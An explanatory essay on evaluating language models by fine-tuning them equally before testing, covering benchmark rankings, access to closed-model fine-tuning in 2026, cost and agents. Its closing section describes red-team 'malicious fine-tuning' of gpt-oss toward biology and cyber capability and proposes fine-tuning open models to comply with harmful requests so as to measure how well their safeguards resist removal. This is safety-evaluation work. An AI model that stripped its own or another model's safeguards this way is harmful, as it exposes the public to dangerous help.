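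Zhang suggests choosing a base model by its perplexity before fine-tuning, which takes less compute than fine-tuning every candidate. This works when the candidates differ a lot in size, as they did in the ranking study. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested a harder case, 50 one-billion-parameter models that differed in their pretraining, and found that perplexity was a misleading guide to which of two models would do better after fine-tuning.

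The researchers trained a classifier on several other measurements to make the same prediction, which cut the error rate by more than half. To turn its predictions into a ranking, they counted each model's predicted wins:

score of model i = the number of other models j for which f(i, j) > 0.5,

where f(i, j) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that i will do better than j after fine-tuning. Among four models, one that the classifier expects to beat all the others scores 3. Perplexity is thus good enough to discard clearly weaker models, but a buyer who has to choose between similar ones needs something better.

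### Choosing a checkpoint or a data mixture

Developers make similar choices while a model is in training, such as which checkpoint to continue from or which mixture of pretraining data to use. Zhang and colleagues recommend their method for these choices too, since ordinary scores can stay near chance while a model improves.

The method would also help a developer avoid choosing one data mixture over another just because it includes a small amount of benchmark-style questions. A model trained on that mixture will probably score higher as released, even if the mixture has taught it nothing else of value. The advantage may disappear if the developer later trains the finished model on instructions and questions. Fine-tuning both trial models on the same questions before comparing them shows whether it would.

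However, the 61 models in the ranking study were all finished releases, so the study doesn't test this use directly. The OLMo-1B experiments offer some support, but they covered only one small model. Checkpoints from a single run are an easy case, because later ones are usually better. Models trained on two different mixtures with equal compute are harder to tell apart, for the same reason that finished models of equal size are.

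Developers of general-purpose models have another reason to want consistent rankings. Zhang and Hardt earlier compared a collection of benchmarks to an election in which each benchmark is a voter. When benchmarks rank models differently, a minor change to the collection can alter which model wins overall, so a developer trying to make one model good at everything has no stable target. Telling each user to consult the benchmark closest to their needs doesn't solve this problem, because training a separate model for every use would cost too much.

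### Buying a finished assistant

Most people use a chatbot as released and never change its weights, so a developer who spent months teaching it to follow instructions has given them something useful. If an evaluator gives every rival model similar training before the comparison, the scores no longer reflect that work.

After fine-tuning on NQ-Open, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version took the top two places among the 61 models. They are very different as assistants, because only one was trained to follow instructions. A buyer who saw only the fine-tuned ranking would not learn of this difference.

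Ordinary benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to whether a model is ready to use. As released, the instruction-tuned Gemma scored well below the base version on NQ-Open, although most people would find the instruction-tuned version much easier to ask questions. Direct evaluation measures a model's readiness for the test, which matches its readiness for users only if the test resembles what they do with it.

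The first version of the ranking paper recommended making the method "a default component of LLM benchmarking". The final version still recommends that it become standard, but adds that it is not meant to replace direct evaluation, which serves a different purpose. This reasonably answers the argument that scores should reflect how ready a model is to use, provided that evaluators publish both scores. A model that ranks much higher after fine-tuning than before is a candidate for further training, while one that ranks lower may still be the right choice for someone who wants to use it as it is.

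### Models that outsiders cannot fine-tune

Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A closed model runs only on its owner's or a partner's computers, so an evaluator can fine-tune it only if one of those companies offers fine-tuning as a service. Access was patchy in 2026, according to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS (Amazon's cloud business), and to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

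| Company | What customers could fine-tune | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing for new customers; active existing ones can start new jobs until 6 January 2027 | November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash; the announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon list no fine-tuning | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nothing through its own programming interface, though customers could ask their Anthropic contact about it | April 2026 |
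| Amazon | Several of its own Nova models, and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku | July 2026 |

OpenAI has withdrawn its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will also shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including any fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. An evaluator could publish a ranking built on those models, but nobody could repeat the test through the ordinary service after the shutdown. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only for customers who had joined by the end of March 2026.

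Google, by contrast, made ordinary fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026. Google Cloud also offers a preview of reinforcement learning for Gemini models, with rewards from a customer's own code or from another model. This could support the one-question stage of the Munich method. The voting stage may be harder to run this way, because each reward depends on the model's other answers.

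Even where a fine-tuning service exists, it is difficult to use for a fair comparison. Each company runs its own training system, so two models could receive the same examples but be trained quite differently. Scoring is also difficult, because most of the ranking study's benchmarks require answer probabilities and a closed service may return only text.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy, but argue that this is the providers' fault. They say science would benefit from models that outsiders can fine-tune, and that a ranking based on fine-tuning gives developers a reason to offer it. That incentive applies mainly to developers whose models score below their potential. A company whose model leads because it is well prepared for the test would be worse off taking part. Providers also have a safety reason to restrict fine-tuning, since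 customers can use it to weaken a model's safeguards. For now, a buyer can't use the method to compare the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Training data and cost

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the makers of new benchmarks supply fine-tuning data with them, because many no longer do. Methods that need few or no labelled examples can partly make up for missing data. But a public training set also gives developers more data to train on before release, which would make direct scores on the same benchmark harder to compare. Benchmark makers could avoid this by keeping the training set private and fine-tuning the models themselves. They would then have to pay for the computing and, for a closed model, send the examples to its owner.

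Fine-tuning every model before testing adds more work for some users than for others. A company that will fine-tune a model anyway only has to repeat the work for a few more candidates. A public leaderboard has to fine-tune every model for every benchmark, and do so again whenever a new model appears. Using fewer benchmarks, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would save less work for a leaderboard that tries to separate close competitors. Zhang lists the extra computation as an open problem, and asks whether fewer training steps or a better choice of examples would give the same rankings.

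### Newer models and longer tasks

The ranking study covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters that were released before 2025. The 2024 study included models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it provides evidence that shared fine-tuning can remove a head start in larger models. However, it did not test whether rankings agree across 24 benchmarks. A larger ranking study could use open models such as Gemma 4 31B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model in the ranking study. Google's *End-to-end guide* explains how to fine-tune it.

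Most of the study's training examples consist of a question and a short answer. Fine-tuning on thousands of these could teach a model that normally reasons at length to skip the reasoning, which alone might lower its score. An evaluator could use worked solutions instead, but someone has to write them, and solutions written by one company's model might suit that company's other models best. Rewarding right answers during training avoids this problem, and the Munich experiments did this successfully with small models on mathematics.

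The gap is wider for agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. The two main studies, the Munich experiments and the work on soft prompts include no long agent tasks and none of the leading closed models of late 2026. It is unclear how well the method would transfer. The 2024 recipe limited each training example to 600 tokens, while the Gemini 4 models can take in and produce about a million tokens in a single task. In the voting stage of the Munich method, a model writes 38,400 answers for MATH500. If each answer were a half-hour attempt to repair a program, that stage would take 19,200 hours of running time per model.

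An agent's score also depends on the software around it, such as the tools it can use and the way it keeps notes. A developer may have trained its model with particular tools, so giving every model the same unfamiliar tools could put that model at a disadvantage. Letting each model use its own tools would leave the preparation unequal. Fine-tuning all of them with the evaluator's tools might solve this, but researchers would have to test whether fine-tuning can replace the way a model learned to use its earlier tools as easily as it teaches a new answer format.

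### The LM-Harmony leaderboard and other uses

The group that ran the ranking study also released LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard. They compare ordinary leaderboards to an exam that rewards a weaker student who crammed over a stronger one who came unprepared, and they say LM-Harmony's ranking is much more likely to hold on a user's own data after fine-tuning. The published results support that claim for models of very different sizes, but much less for models of the same size with similar scores.

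The project's documentation lists the 61 models from the paper. Someone choosing a model in December 2026 would have to run the released code to compare newer options, such as Gemma 4, in the same way. The leaderboard's list is therefore more useful for demonstrating the method than for choosing a current model.

Other researchers have begun to adopt the method as a research tool. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel describe their procedure as a form of tune-before-test. Regular use by a large independent leaderboard would be a more demanding test of the method, because developers would then have a reason to look for ways around it.

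### Fine-tuning in safety tests

Safety researchers also fine-tune models before testing them, but usually to find out how dangerous one model could become. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this approach "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment.

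The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. At most, it slightly increased what open models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Equal treatment matters much less for this purpose. The researchers wanted to know how far an attacker with the weights could get, so they had reason to use whatever training worked best for this model, even if it would have suited another badly. An evaluator who trains 61 models a little too briefly will score them all too low but may still rank them roughly correctly. Safety researchers who train one model too briefly, however, may conclude that it is safe to release when it isn't. Tune-before-test uses a small shared dataset and a fixed budget, so its scores should not be used as an upper limit on what a model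 can do.

Some safety benchmarks measure how models behave, and fine-tuning every model on the same data would destroy that information. Suppose one assistant refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with a crime and another refuses 60. After an evaluator fine-tunes both on thousands of examples of polite refusals, each refuses 99. The new scores show that both models can learn to refuse, but the public will use the released version of the second model, which helps with 40 of the requests.

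In the causal model of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, T is the amount of training on the test task. Differences in T distort comparisons of mathematical ability, so the evaluator sets T to the same value for every model. But on a test of refusals, T includes the developer's safety training, and setting it to the same value removes what the evaluator wants to compare. The same applies to tests of whether a model flatters its users, admits its mistakes or follows instructions hidden in a web page.

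Equal fine-tuning can still help with some safety questions. A model may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it refuses to answer or mishandles the format, and fine-tuning could reveal knowledge that the released model's score misses. Evaluators could also train several open-weight models on the same data to comply with harmful requests, then measure how often each one still refuses. This would fairly rank the models by how well their safeguards resist removal, which matters because developers can't control what happens to open weights after release.
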